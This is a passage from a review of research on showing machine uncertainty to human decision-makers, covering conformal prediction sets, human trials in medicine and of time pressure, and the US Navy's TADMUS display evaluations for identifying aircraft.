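Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, have the person propose a set first. The machine then removes unlikely classes from the proposal and adds likely ones the person has missed. If H is the person's set and C the final one, the designer chooses two error rates, ε and δ, and requires that

$$P(Y \notin C \mid Y \in H) \le \varepsilon, \qquad P(Y \in C \mid Y \notin H) \ge 1 - \delta$$

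The first condition limits how often the machine removes a true class that the person listed. The second requires it to recover a certain share of the true classes the person missed. The smallest sets that satisfy both conditions use two cut-offs, one for classes the person proposed and one for all others. The designer calibrates each cut-off on the matching group of labelled cases.

On the noisiest photographs in the 16-class collection, sets of the two labels people chose most often contained the true class 80% of the time. After the machine changed these sets, coverage rose to 90% and the average size was 1.49 classes. Sets made by the machine alone averaged 1.65 classes at about the same coverage. Each "human" set combined recorded answers from several people. The researchers measured the quality of the final sets but did not test whether a person could choose correctly from them.

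*Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people counted shapes in cluttered images over 1,000 interactions. They saw each image for one second and guessed a range of three numbers. An AI model that had seen a noisy copy of the image replied with its own set. People then looked again for half a second, revised their range, received another set and gave a final answer. They could keep numbers that the model had left out, so they did not have to choose from its set.

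In one version of the system, people whose first range contained the true count later dropped that number 5.1% of the time when the machine's sets included it and 35.3% of the time when they did not. In another version, people who had missed the true count found it 35.8% of the time when the machine's set included it and 6.4% of the time when it did not. Part of these differences may come from the images, since the machine probably made more mistakes on hard images, where people were also less sure.

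A comparison between versions of the system is more convincing because the researchers assigned people to them at random. People abandoned correct answers more often when the system could leave the correct answer out of the set in up to 30% of interactions than when the limit was 5%. Omissions therefore seem to mislead people even when they are free to choose an answer outside the set. For example, an operator who has correctly identified an airliner could switch to a wrong answer after seeing a set without "airliner".

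The system stayed within its limits by loosening a cut-off after each error and tightening it slightly after each success. This works even if people change their behaviour, but the system must learn the true answer after every case. A military unit may wait days for confirmation of an aircraft's identity, or never get it.

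## A trial of who gains from prediction sets

Average accuracy can rise even if prediction sets make people worse at some kinds of cases. In the comparison of conformal sets with lists of three, people with sets tended to do worse than unaided people on a few objects that the classifier recognised poorly. Cresswell, Kumar, Sui and Belbahri ran a new trial to test whether sets help people more with some groups of cases than with others. They call such unequal benefit "disparate impact". They were concerned that a doctor might diagnose some patients better with the sets and others worse.

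### Tasks, groups and displays

The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited 600 people online. Each person did one of three tasks:

- **Photographs:** choose a person's occupation from 20 options after seeing a photograph for one second. The groups were people who looked under 25, 25 to 65, over 65, or of unknown age.
- **Biographies:** choose a person's occupation from ten options after reading a short biography. The groups were women and men.
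- **Recordings:** choose which of eight emotions an actor's voice expresses. The groups were again women and men.

The groups are the people who appear in the test material, not the participants. On each task, 50 participants had no help, and 50 saw each of three kinds of prediction set, all with a 90% coverage target:

- **One cut-off:** ordinary conformal sets, with the same cut-off for every group.
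- **Separate cut-offs:** conformal sets calibrated within each group, so that all groups have about the same coverage.
- **Average-size sets:** every class whose softmax score exceeds a limit. The researchers adjusted the average set size until about 90% of sets on held-out data contained the right answer. These sets have no formal guarantee.

Participants practised on 20 examples and then answered 50 test questions. They had no time limit, and the screen showed the correct answer after each response.

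### Benefit to each group

The researchers measured benefit with odds ratios. If people label a group correctly with probability $p_0$ without help and $p$ with sets, then

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

With an odds ratio of 1.2, accuracy would rise from 60% to about 64%, while a ratio below 1 means the sets lowered accuracy. The benefit ratio is the highest group's odds ratio divided by the lowest group's, and it equals 1 if all groups gain equally. The estimates account for differences in case difficulty and for repeated answers from the same person.

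| Task | Sets | Largest coverage gap between groups | Largest gap in average set size | Benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | One cut-off | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Separate cut-offs | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Photographs | Average-size | 5.8 points | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | One cut-off | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Separate cut-offs | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
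| Biographies | Average-size | 3.3 points | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Recordings | One cut-off | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Recordings | Separate cut-offs | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| Recordings | Average-size | 2.8 points | 0.12 | 1.02 |

Separate cut-offs brought the groups' coverage closer together on every task, but they made the benefit less equal than a single cut-off did. On recordings, sets with one cut-off helped about equally with women's voices (an odds ratio of 1.34) and men's (1.36). With separate cut-offs, the odds ratios were 1.43 for women's voices and 1.12 for men's. On photographs, separate cut-offs lowered the odds ratio for the oldest group from 1.08 to 0.91, which would mean people did worse than with no help, but neither figure was statistically significant.

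The differences are smaller in plain accuracy. Cresswell's team plotted the gap in accuracy gains between the group that gained most and the group that gained least, which ranged from about zero to about six percentage points. On biographies, the gap was between three and four points with all three kinds of set.

The gap between groups can widen without lowering overall accuracy. In the biography task, separate cut-offs raised the odds ratio for women from 1.46 to 1.91 and lowered it for men from 1.63 to 1.44. Accuracy for both groups was still higher than with no help.

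### Why equal coverage can widen the gap

Cresswell's team propose the following explanation:

1. The classifier is weaker on one group, so the true class often gets a low score there.
2. With one cut-off, the weak group tends to get larger sets and lower coverage than the strong group.
3. To equalize coverage, the designer loosens the weak group's cut-off, which adds more classes to its sets. The strong group has coverage to spare, so its cut-off tightens and its sets shrink.
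4. People choose more accurately from small sets, so the strong group gains more than the weak one.

The coverage gap in step 2 follows from simple arithmetic. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, show that under a single cut-off, excess coverage in some groups must balance the shortfall in others. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of cases and has coverage $c_g$, then, with plenty of calibration data and no tied scores,

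$$\sum_g p_g\,\bigl(c_g - (1-\alpha)\bigr) = 0$$

For example, if three-quarters of tracks are at close range and have 93% coverage, the distant quarter must have 81% for overall coverage to be 90%. Gao and colleagues also prove that when groups differ in difficulty, a designer cannot in general equalize both coverage and average set size across them.

In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the photograph task with an AI model in place of the participants. They used the same type of classifier, and their sets were similar to those in the human trial. The table shows their results for the youngest and oldest groups, including results for sets built to be nearly equal in size, which the human trial did not test.

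| Group | Sets | Coverage | Average set size | Singletons | AI model's gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | One cut-off | 95.3% | 2.17 | 50% | 2.5 points |
| Under 25 | Separate cut-offs | 92.0% | 1.62 | 67% | 3.9 points |
| Under 25 | Near-equal size | 94.6% | 3.47 | 0% | 1.2 points |
| Over 65 | One cut-off | 84.6% | 2.91 | 19% | 4.3 points |
| Over 65 | Separate cut-offs | 89.0% | 4.31 | 0% | 0.1 points |
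| Over 65 | Near-equal size | 85.7% | 3.53 | 0% | 0.8 points |

Only 91 test photographs showed people over 65. Separate cut-offs raised the number of sets containing the right occupation from 77 to 81, but they also added 1.4 occupations to the average set and eliminated all 17 sets that listed a single occupation. The sets then gave the AI model almost no benefit for this group.

### How strong the evidence is

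Cresswell's team compared the most and least improved groups in each of the nine combinations of task and set type. The benefit was more unequal where the two groups differed more in average set size or in how often their sets had a single label. This inequality had no clear relationship with differences in coverage or adoption rate. But nine data points are few for a correlation, and the researchers did not vary set size on its own.

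Set size cannot be the only cause of the differences in benefit. For biographies, the average-size sets were almost exactly the same size for women and men, yet their benefit ratio of 1.34 was as high as that of the sets with separate cut-offs. For photographs, the average-size sets had a larger maximum size gap but a lower benefit ratio than the sets with one cut-off.

Some of the inequality may also be due to chance. The benefit ratio compares the best-served group with the worst-served one, so random errors tend to push it above 1, especially with four groups. When Liu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the AI model's answers for photographs with one cut-off, the average ratio was 1.23, compared with 1.09 in the original data. Cresswell's team compared the ratios for one cut-off and separate cut-offs without testing whether the difference was significant. The ratio rose with separate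 cut-offs on all three tasks, which would happen one time in eight if a rise and a fall were equally likely on each task. The harm from equal coverage is plausible, but the trial does not establish its size.

### Equal set sizes as an alternative

Cresswell's team recommend aiming for equal average set sizes, or equal shares of singletons, instead of equal coverage. None of their participants used sets built to meet either goal. The closest case was the recordings task with one cut-off, where sets for women and men happened to be almost the same size. The two groups gained equally, although their coverage differed by 3.9 points.

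Liu and colleagues tested the idea more directly with AI models. They used backward conformal prediction, which limits the size of the set and lets coverage vary. On photographs, this gave a benefit ratio of 1.09, compared with 1.38 for separate cut-offs. A single cut-off also gave 1.09, and it raised the AI model's overall accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 1.5 for the near-equal sets from the backward method. Those sets were longer on average, and none contained just one label. They also left a coverage gap of almost nine points between the youngest and oldest groups.

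On recordings, sets of nearly equal size gave lower accuracy and a less equal benefit than a single cut-off. In a fourth task, predicting income from census records, they were no fairer than the other two methods. Making sets equal in size does not help much if the designer does it by making everyone's sets long.

Another method, which groups occupations with similar patterns of scores into clusters and calibrates a cut-off for each cluster, did better on photographs. It ignores the person's age. The AI model's accuracy on the oldest group was 72.9% with this method, against 69.5% with one cut-off and 65.4% with separate cut-offs for each age group. The clustered sets for this group were slightly longer than those with one cut-off, so it seems to matter which extra classes a set includes as well as how many.

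AI models are an imperfect substitute for people. Like the human trial, Liu and colleagues found that separate cut-offs were less fair than one cut-off on all three shared tasks. But on biographies, they found this only after adjusting for how often the AI model chose from the set. Without the adjustment, one cut-off had the worse benefit ratio, at 1.27 against 1.10 for separate cut-offs. They included the adjustment partly because the unadjusted result disagreed with the human trial, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm the trial's result.

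### Skin lesions

Medical imaging shows a similar conflict between equal coverage and equal set size. In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) built prediction sets for photographs of 114 skin conditions and compared patients with different skin types. They measured disparity by summing the differences between every pair of skin types and dividing by the number of types. With APS and a 90% coverage target, calibrating separately for each skin type reduced the disparity in coverage only from 0.026 to 0.024 but raised the disparity in set size from 3.5 to 9.7.

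Lu and colleagues consider the larger differences in set size useful because they reflect real differences in uncertainty between patients. This is a reasonable argument for equal coverage. A doctor who sees a long set could order a biopsy, whereas participants in the human trial had to answer without further information. The trial may therefore underestimate the value of long sets to users who can investigate further. Lu and colleagues interviewed four clinicians about possible uses, but no doctors used the sets to make diagnoses.

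*Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) examined skin lesions grouped by patients' sex, age and body site. Most prediction sets contained one or two diagnoses at an 80% coverage target. The paper plots the set sizes but gives no group averages in the text, and the study had no human decision-makers. It therefore cannot show whether some patients would benefit more than others from prediction sets.

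### From groups of people to types of aircraft

None of these studies tested aircraft identification, so applying their results to it is an inference. The closest parallel to an age group is a condition that is known before the system classifies an object, such as distance, sensor type or image quality. If a classifier is weak on blurred photographs and the designer calibrates a separate cut-off for them, the sets for those photographs would probably grow, as they did for people over 65, and help the operator less. Making set sizes equal instead would keep these sets shorter, but they would omit the correct type more often.

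A rare aircraft type might also tend to get large sets, but the parallel is weaker because the system does not have the true type in advance. A looser cut-off for "airliner" also adds that label to the sets of some military aircraft, so some types that the classifier recognises well would get larger sets too.

With the common cut-off, an overconfident classifier could give a rare type a short set that omits the true type. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* proposes a cut-off between the common one and the class's own. In the earlier aircraft example, the common cut-off was 0.85 and the airliner cut-off was 0.97. A halfway cut-off of 0.91 would include "airliner" whenever its softmax score was at least 0.09, compared with 0.15 under the common cut-off and 0.03 under the airliner cut-off. Compared with the airliner cut-off, it would shorten some sets but give up some of the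 extra coverage for real airliners.

The goal also differs, because patients have a claim to equal benefit from a medical system, while a commander has little reason to want equal gains for helicopters and transports. Avoiding an attack on an airliner matters far more. A rule that kept sets equally short could remove "airliner" from the screen in the cases where the classifier has most trouble recognising one. A separate coverage requirement for airliners would guard against this, but the designer would still need to test operators with the longer sets.

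## Doctors given several diagnoses, and advice under time pressure

Almost everyone in the trials of prediction sets described so far was an online volunteer, and none of those trials reported a deadline for answering. Doctors are useful specialists to compare with these volunteers because they already work with differential diagnoses, which are lists of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, notes that prediction sets seem to match this practice and could help doctors rule critical conditions in or out. But Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, found 14 papers on clinical uses of conformal prediction, and most were written without input from practising clinicians.

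### Cardiologists given one reading or several

Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, asked 62 cardiologists to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs). One group received a single suggested diagnosis for each recording, and the other received a set of possible diagnoses. The researchers also tested the effect of adding a written explanation. They simulated the advice instead of running a working system, which is known as a "Wizard-of-Oz" design.

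Cardiologists given sets of diagnoses were significantly more accurate than those given a single suggestion. The advantage was clearest on complex cases (Cohen's d = 0.53) and among cardiologists with fewer than ten years of experience (d = 0.67). Explanations relevant to the case raised accuracy further (d = 0.62). These results come from specialists doing a task they know, unlike the results from online volunteers.

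The study is weaker evidence about how sets from a working classifier would perform. A set with several members usually contains the right diagnosis more often than a single suggestion does, and that alone could explain some of the gain. In their summary of the results, the researchers report accuracy but not how often the cardiologists followed wrong advice, and they mention no time limit.

### Radiologists given five ranked diagnoses

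A ranked list did much less for the radiologists studied by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The 101 participants worked in the United States and had 13.6 years of medical experience on average. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing it from a menu. A control group had no help. The other groups saw advice from GPT-4, an older language model from OpenAI, in one of three formats:

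- **Single diagnosis:** the model's best guess, with little or no explanation.
- **Differential diagnosis:** the five most likely diagnoses in ranked order, each with a short justification.
- **Step-by-step reasoning:** one diagnosis, with the reasoning that led to it.

The differential diagnosis is a top-5 list, not a prediction set. In the table, "followed" means the radiologist gave the model's diagnosis, or the first one on the list. The ranges show how the rate differed between correct and incorrect model explanations.

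| Format | Model's only or first diagnosis correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Followed it when correct | Followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

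Radiologists with the list did no better than those with a single diagnosis, and were 9.7 points less accurate than those with step-by-step reasoning. They were also far more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. The list's first entry was wrong for seven of the 20 patients, and for three of those seven the right diagnosis was further down. When the first entry was wrong, most radiologists accepted it despite the alternatives on the screen.

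Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors who see a list of named conditions may stop considering others. They cite older research in which people thought longer lists of possible causes were more complete, even when the lists left out important causes. If this explanation is right, it could also apply to prediction sets, particularly long ones.

However, the quality of the advice differed between formats, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the list. The model made five, seven and four wrong diagnoses in the three formats, and some of these mistakes may have been easier to spot than others. When the researchers looked only at patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the list's disadvantage disappeared: accuracy was 78% in the control group, 90% with a single diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with step-by-step reasoning. The advice must have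 been right for most of these patients, though, so this analysis gives little evidence about how doctors handle wrong lists. Step-by-step reasoning still performed best in a statistical model that included all the patients and adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

The list was also long, averaging 209 words, compared with 63 for the single diagnosis. A set of two or three aircraft names would be shorter, but it would give the operator no reasoning to check.

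### Probabilities for every skin diagnosis

In an earlier and larger comparison, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recruited 302 people from 41 countries. More than half were certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology trainees or general practitioners. They sorted images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help:

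- the classifier's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- the classifier's probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses, which the classifier had retrieved from a database
- the share of earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis.

The seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The human ratings also helped, but the probability of malignancy and the similar images did not. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that the form of the help should suit the decision. The probability of malignancy may help a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy, but it does not distinguish among seven diagnoses. Likewise, an operator could not tell from a label such as "hostile, 0.84" what type of aircraft is approaching.

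This display may have worked better than the radiologists' list because it covered every permitted answer, so it could not omit the right one, and because it showed the classifier's probability for each diagnosis. When participants changed their minds, they nearly always switched to the classifier's top diagnosis, and they switched more often when its probability was far above that of their own choice. Those who kept a diagnosis different from the top one had usually chosen one the classifier ranked second or third.

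The benefit depended on experience and confidence. The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, compared with 14.7% for experts. Experts gained about 13 points when they were unsure of their first answer and nothing when they were confident. The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered, so the results for unsure and confident experts depend on speed being a reasonable measure of confidence.

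To test the effect of a faulty classifier, the researchers showed 155 people some images with the probabilities rearranged to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with the normal output and fell by 6.3 points with the faulty output. Participants at every level of experience were vulnerable. They had all made an unaided diagnosis before seeing the probabilities, but this did not fully protect them.

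In a smaller test without a time limit, 11 doctors reconsidered patients they had examined in person, without being told they had seen them before. When the doctors were shown the seven probabilities, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. In 7 of 45 decisions about harmless lesions, they switched from removing the lesion to monitoring it. They did not make more such switches for malignant lesions. The group is too small for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that showing the probabilities can change specialists' treatment decisions as well as their diagnoses.

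### Volunteers with a 60-second timer

Most experiments with deadlines have used single recommendations. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 online volunteers spent 20 minutes on logic puzzles. In each puzzle, they chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. Some people saw a timer that counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle and turned red at zero, but they could still answer after that.

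The machine recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. One group saw its recommendation with the puzzle. Another group had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could revise, with a suggested limit of 20 seconds. Participants scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for the second-best and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows how the timer changed their average score, their speed, and how often they followed wrong or second-best recommendations.

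| Recommendation | Score: no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle: no timer → timer | Poor advice followed: no timer → timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Before the first answer | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After the first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Seeing a recommendation at the start raised scores by an average of 0.11 points per puzzle without the timer and 0.23 with it. The gain was larger with the timer because unaided people did much worse under pressure. But people who saw the recommendation first also followed poor advice much more often than people who answered before seeing it. Answering first took about 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and the two groups' scores were about the same.

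People may differ in an important way that the averages don't show. Some participants followed poor advice throughout the session. Another group received a random mix of advice types under the timer. In that group, people prone to following poor advice scored about 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. People less prone to following poor advice did about equally well either way, and were faster when the advice came first. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs a separate test before a designer relies on it.

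An earlier version of the experiment, with 159 people, switched the timer on and off every five minutes. Participants did not follow poor advice significantly more often when the timer was on. But once they had worked with the timer, they kept answering quickly after it disappeared, which would have hidden some of the effect.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a much shorter time limit. They asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Participants judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with a machine's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

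Without the machine's estimates, the average error was 13.6 percentage points with no countdown and 15.3 with one. With the estimates, it was 11.7 and 12.2. The estimates improved accuracy and seemed to reduce the effect of time pressure, although this reduction was not statistically significant. Some of the improvement in accuracy could be due to practice, because the round with the machine always came second.

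The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, because a common type of genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In 38 of 560 assisted judgements (7%), a participant who had been right alone switched to the wrong side when the machine's estimate was also wrong. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. Correct advice corrected a wrong judgement 29 times, so by this measure the machine did slightly more harm than good, even though it reduced the average error.

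The participants had made their first judgements two weeks earlier, and people often give a different estimate when they see the same image again. So some of the 38 changes might have happened without any advice.

The countdown did increase the influence of the machine's estimate. If $I$ is a person's unaided estimate, $A$ the machine's and $F$ the final one, the researchers measured reliance as

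$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|F-I|}{|F-A|+|F-I|}$$

Someone who estimated 20% alone, saw a machine estimate of 40% and answered 30% would have a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but significant difference. When participants switched to the wrong side of the threshold, their average error was 19 points without the countdown and 28 with it. Each of these error averages comes from only 19 judgements, so the difference between them is uncertain.

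More experienced participants relied less on the machine. Participants who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so an operator's confidence in an assisted identification might not be a good sign that the identification is correct.

### Emergency clinicians with 30 seconds after the briefing

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, simulated a task closer to the operator's, in which information arrives piece by piece. The participants were 35 surgeons, emergency clinicians and critical-care clinicians from six US health systems. Each listened to 12 spoken accounts of injured children, lasting 73 to 108 seconds, and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had a further 30 seconds after each account to finish.

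For some cases, a screen summarised the facts as the speaker gave them. For others, it also showed a recommendation for each decision after the speaker finished. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and deliberately made a quarter of them wrong.

Without support, clinicians made the right decision about 56% of the time. With the summary and recommendations, they were right 64% to 68% of the time, depending on when they settled on their final answer. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times higher, a significant difference. The summary alone did not significantly improve accuracy.

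The recommendations probably explain only part of this gain. Clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a recommendation in 16 of 408 decisions, about 4%. Their answers before any recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for people who had only the summary, although both groups had seen the same information up to that point. Chance or differences between the cases may account for some of the gap.

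Wrong recommendations appeared to cause few errors. Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and answered incorrectly in 34 of them. In 26 of those 34, they had already chosen the wrong answer before seeing the recommendation, so the advice could have caused at most eight errors. Twelve of the 35 clinicians said they ignored the recommendations altogether.

Every case had a time limit, so the experiment cannot show how the limit affected accuracy or how often participants followed wrong advice. The limit was not very tight, since participants ran out of time in only 8 of 816 decisions.

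### Advice before or after a first judgement

Under time pressure, the rate of following wrong advice rose by 18 points among volunteers who saw the advice first but did not rise among pathologists. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers counted. Swaroop and colleagues divided by the number of poor recommendations, while Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assisted judgements and counted only changes that crossed the 25% line. The 7% would therefore exclude a pathologist's move from 40% to 60% because of a bad estimate. The pathologists' reliance score, which does include such shifts, rose under time pressure, as the volunteers' did.

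The timing of advice also helps explain the pattern. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information one receives, and people with little time have less chance to move away from it. The anchor can be a recommendation, if that comes first, or people's own answer if they judge the case before seeing advice, in which case they may reject good advice as well as bad.

Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that fit this account. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, people saw a machine's prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, people made a first decision before seeing the recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to accept it. The emergency clinicians' behaviour fits too, because they had often decided before the recommendation arrived,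 and most of them then kept their answer whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

Delaying the advice therefore has a drawback. Clinicians gave a wrong answer in 69 of the decisions where they saw a correct recommendation, and in 51 of those they had chosen that answer before seeing the recommendation. Spitzer and colleagues cite medical research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but helped little when they came later. The best timing depends on how often the machine is right, how well the person can judge alone, and whether there is time to make a judgment first and then consider the advice.

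More time may not be enough to protect people from wrong advice when the stakes are high. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 volunteers diagnosed a fictional bone disease from computer-generated images, with no deadline. Some read that the disease was mild and that they could lose a small bonus, while others read that it was life-threatening and that they could lose three times as much. The high-stakes group took longer to decide but followed wrong advice more often. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer that the machine contradicted, but this benefit disappeared in the high-stakes group. The volunteers risked only a small amount of money, so the result may not apply to professionals responsible for lives.

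### Sets, specialists and a deadline together

None of these studies reports testing prediction sets on specialists working to a deadline. The cardiologists had sets but no reported time limit, while the pathologists and emergency clinicians had time limits but received only one recommendation per decision. Their separate results are not enough to predict how sets would work under time pressure, because a set could affect anchoring in more than one way. A set of two diagnoses might keep a hurried specialist from fixing on either one. The specialist might instead fix on the first, as many of the radiologists did with their ranked list, or compare the two carefully and never consider a third.

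## Uncertainty displays tested on people who identify targets

Military researchers have tested several other ways of showing uncertainty, some of them on officers and soldiers who had to decide quickly. One of the most detailed came from the US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme (TADMUS), which began after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing everyone on board. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that a congressional investigation suggested emotional stress may have contributed to the mistake.

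*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) gives the attack on the USS Stark as a second reason for the programme. The Stark's commander did not fire on an approaching aircraft because he believed it was harmless, and members of his crew died. A display that only made crews slower to fire would help prevent mistakes like the one on the Vincennes, but would make mistakes like the one on the Stark more likely.

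Both decisions were hard because the same data can fit either a threat or a harmless aircraft. A crew with complete data would consider about twelve variables, and two or three of them are rarely enough to tell whether an aircraft is a threat. Crews generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly between those heights. An aircraft that does not answer radio warnings may be attacking, or it may lack the equipment to receive them.

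### A panel of evidence, counter-evidence and assumptions

The TADMUS researchers built a prototype screen for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who decide together whether to engage. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes its six panels. The "basis for assessment" panel was the most like a prediction set. It showed whether the system assessed a track as a threat or a non-threat, and it let the officers examine the alternative. For each hypothesis, it listed the evidence for and against it and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. The table shows what the panel might contain for an invented track.

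| | Threat | Non-threat |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting evidence | Flying towards the ship, no reply to warnings | Close to a civil air lane |
| Counter-evidence | Close to a civil air lane | Flying towards the ship, no reply to warnings |
| Assumptions | It is carrying a weapon | Its radio cannot receive the warnings |

The layout follows a theory that people reason about conflicting evidence by building a story that accounts for every fact, using assumptions to explain the facts that do not fit. Writing the assumptions down lets the crew check them. In an example from Morrison and colleagues, a crew that must assume a track is armed in order to call it a threat could send a friendly aircraft to look.

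The designers also hoped to reduce bias. In earlier simulations, some experienced teams had kept their first threat assessment throughout a scenario despite new information. Hutchins and colleagues cite research in which people formed a few hypotheses from early data and struggled to add others later. They also cite a study in which Army intelligence analysts were less likely to look only for confirming evidence when displays explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions.

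The designers did not expect officers to read these lists in an emergency. They arranged the panels by complexity, with the simplest at the top. The upper half of the screen held three panels for a quick decision to shoot or not:

- **Track summary:** the aircraft's current speed, course, altitude and range, with the system's assessment.
- **Track history:** a graph of its recent movements, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's own.
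- **Response manager:** the planned actions, such as issuing a warning, with the earliest and latest times at which each would work.

"Basis for assessment" was in the lower half, with the other detailed panels. The designers chose this order because experienced officers usually compare a situation with ones they already know, a strategy that seems to work well when they have between several seconds and two minutes. In an earlier analysis of naval officers, 87% of exchanges about what was happening involved this matching, and 12% involved building a new explanation. A graph of past movements suits matching. It also means officers don't have to remember earlier values, and teams under pressure had mixed up whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

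### The evaluation with eight Navy teams

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the prototype on eight teams of expert Navy officers in a simulated combat information centre. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual displays and two with the prototype added. The scenarios presented many aircraft in a short time, many of them with unclear intentions. The researchers varied the order of scenarios and displays between teams.

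| Measure | Result with the prototype added |
|---|---|
| Critical tracks that teams named early and midway through | Significantly more |
| Critical tracks that teams named late in the scenario | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings to threatening aircraft and use of radar to illuminate them | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
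| Share of communications about critical tracks | No significant difference |

Five independent experts had decided which tracks were critical. Naming them earlier gives a crew more options, so the prototype as a whole seems to have been useful. But the researchers do not report how often the teams mistook a friendly or neutral aircraft for an enemy, the error that led to the programme. They argue that fewer warnings could be a good sign, because a crew that understands the situation may see no need to provoke an aircraft. The experiment does not test that idea, because it found no difference in warnings.

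The evaluation provides much less evidence about "basis for assessment", because the researchers lacked the resources to measure what each panel contributed. Observers checked once a minute whether the two officers were looking at the prototype, and they were in 66% of the checks. The officers mostly used its upper half. Afterwards, officers rated the evidence panel as a substantial help when data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft.

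Such ratings can be misleading. *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for the Australian defence research organisation, describes an experiment in which people made worse decisions with more detailed information but believed they had done better. The officers' opinions therefore show that they found the panel acceptable, but not that it prevented mistakes.

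Officers were less pleased with another panel, which used coloured squares to show how well a track's features matched those of known threats. They did not use it as intended, and the designers removed it from the next version. This panel came closer than any of the others to showing a classifier's scores feature by feature.

*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes a plan for a later experiment that would have recorded use of the panels more precisely. It would compare eight six-person teams using ordinary displays with eight teams using the prototype. Each team would work through four 30-minute scenarios while an eye tracker recorded which parts of the prototype the tactical action officer looked at. But the teams with the prototype would also receive extra training in decision making and teamwork, so the experiment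 could not show with certainty that any one panel caused a difference in performance.

### Readiness to call a target hostile

A display can change how readily people call a target hostile without making them better at telling enemies from friends. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, measures the two effects separately. If $H$ is the share of enemies that a person engages and $F$ is the share of friends the person engages by mistake, then

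$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

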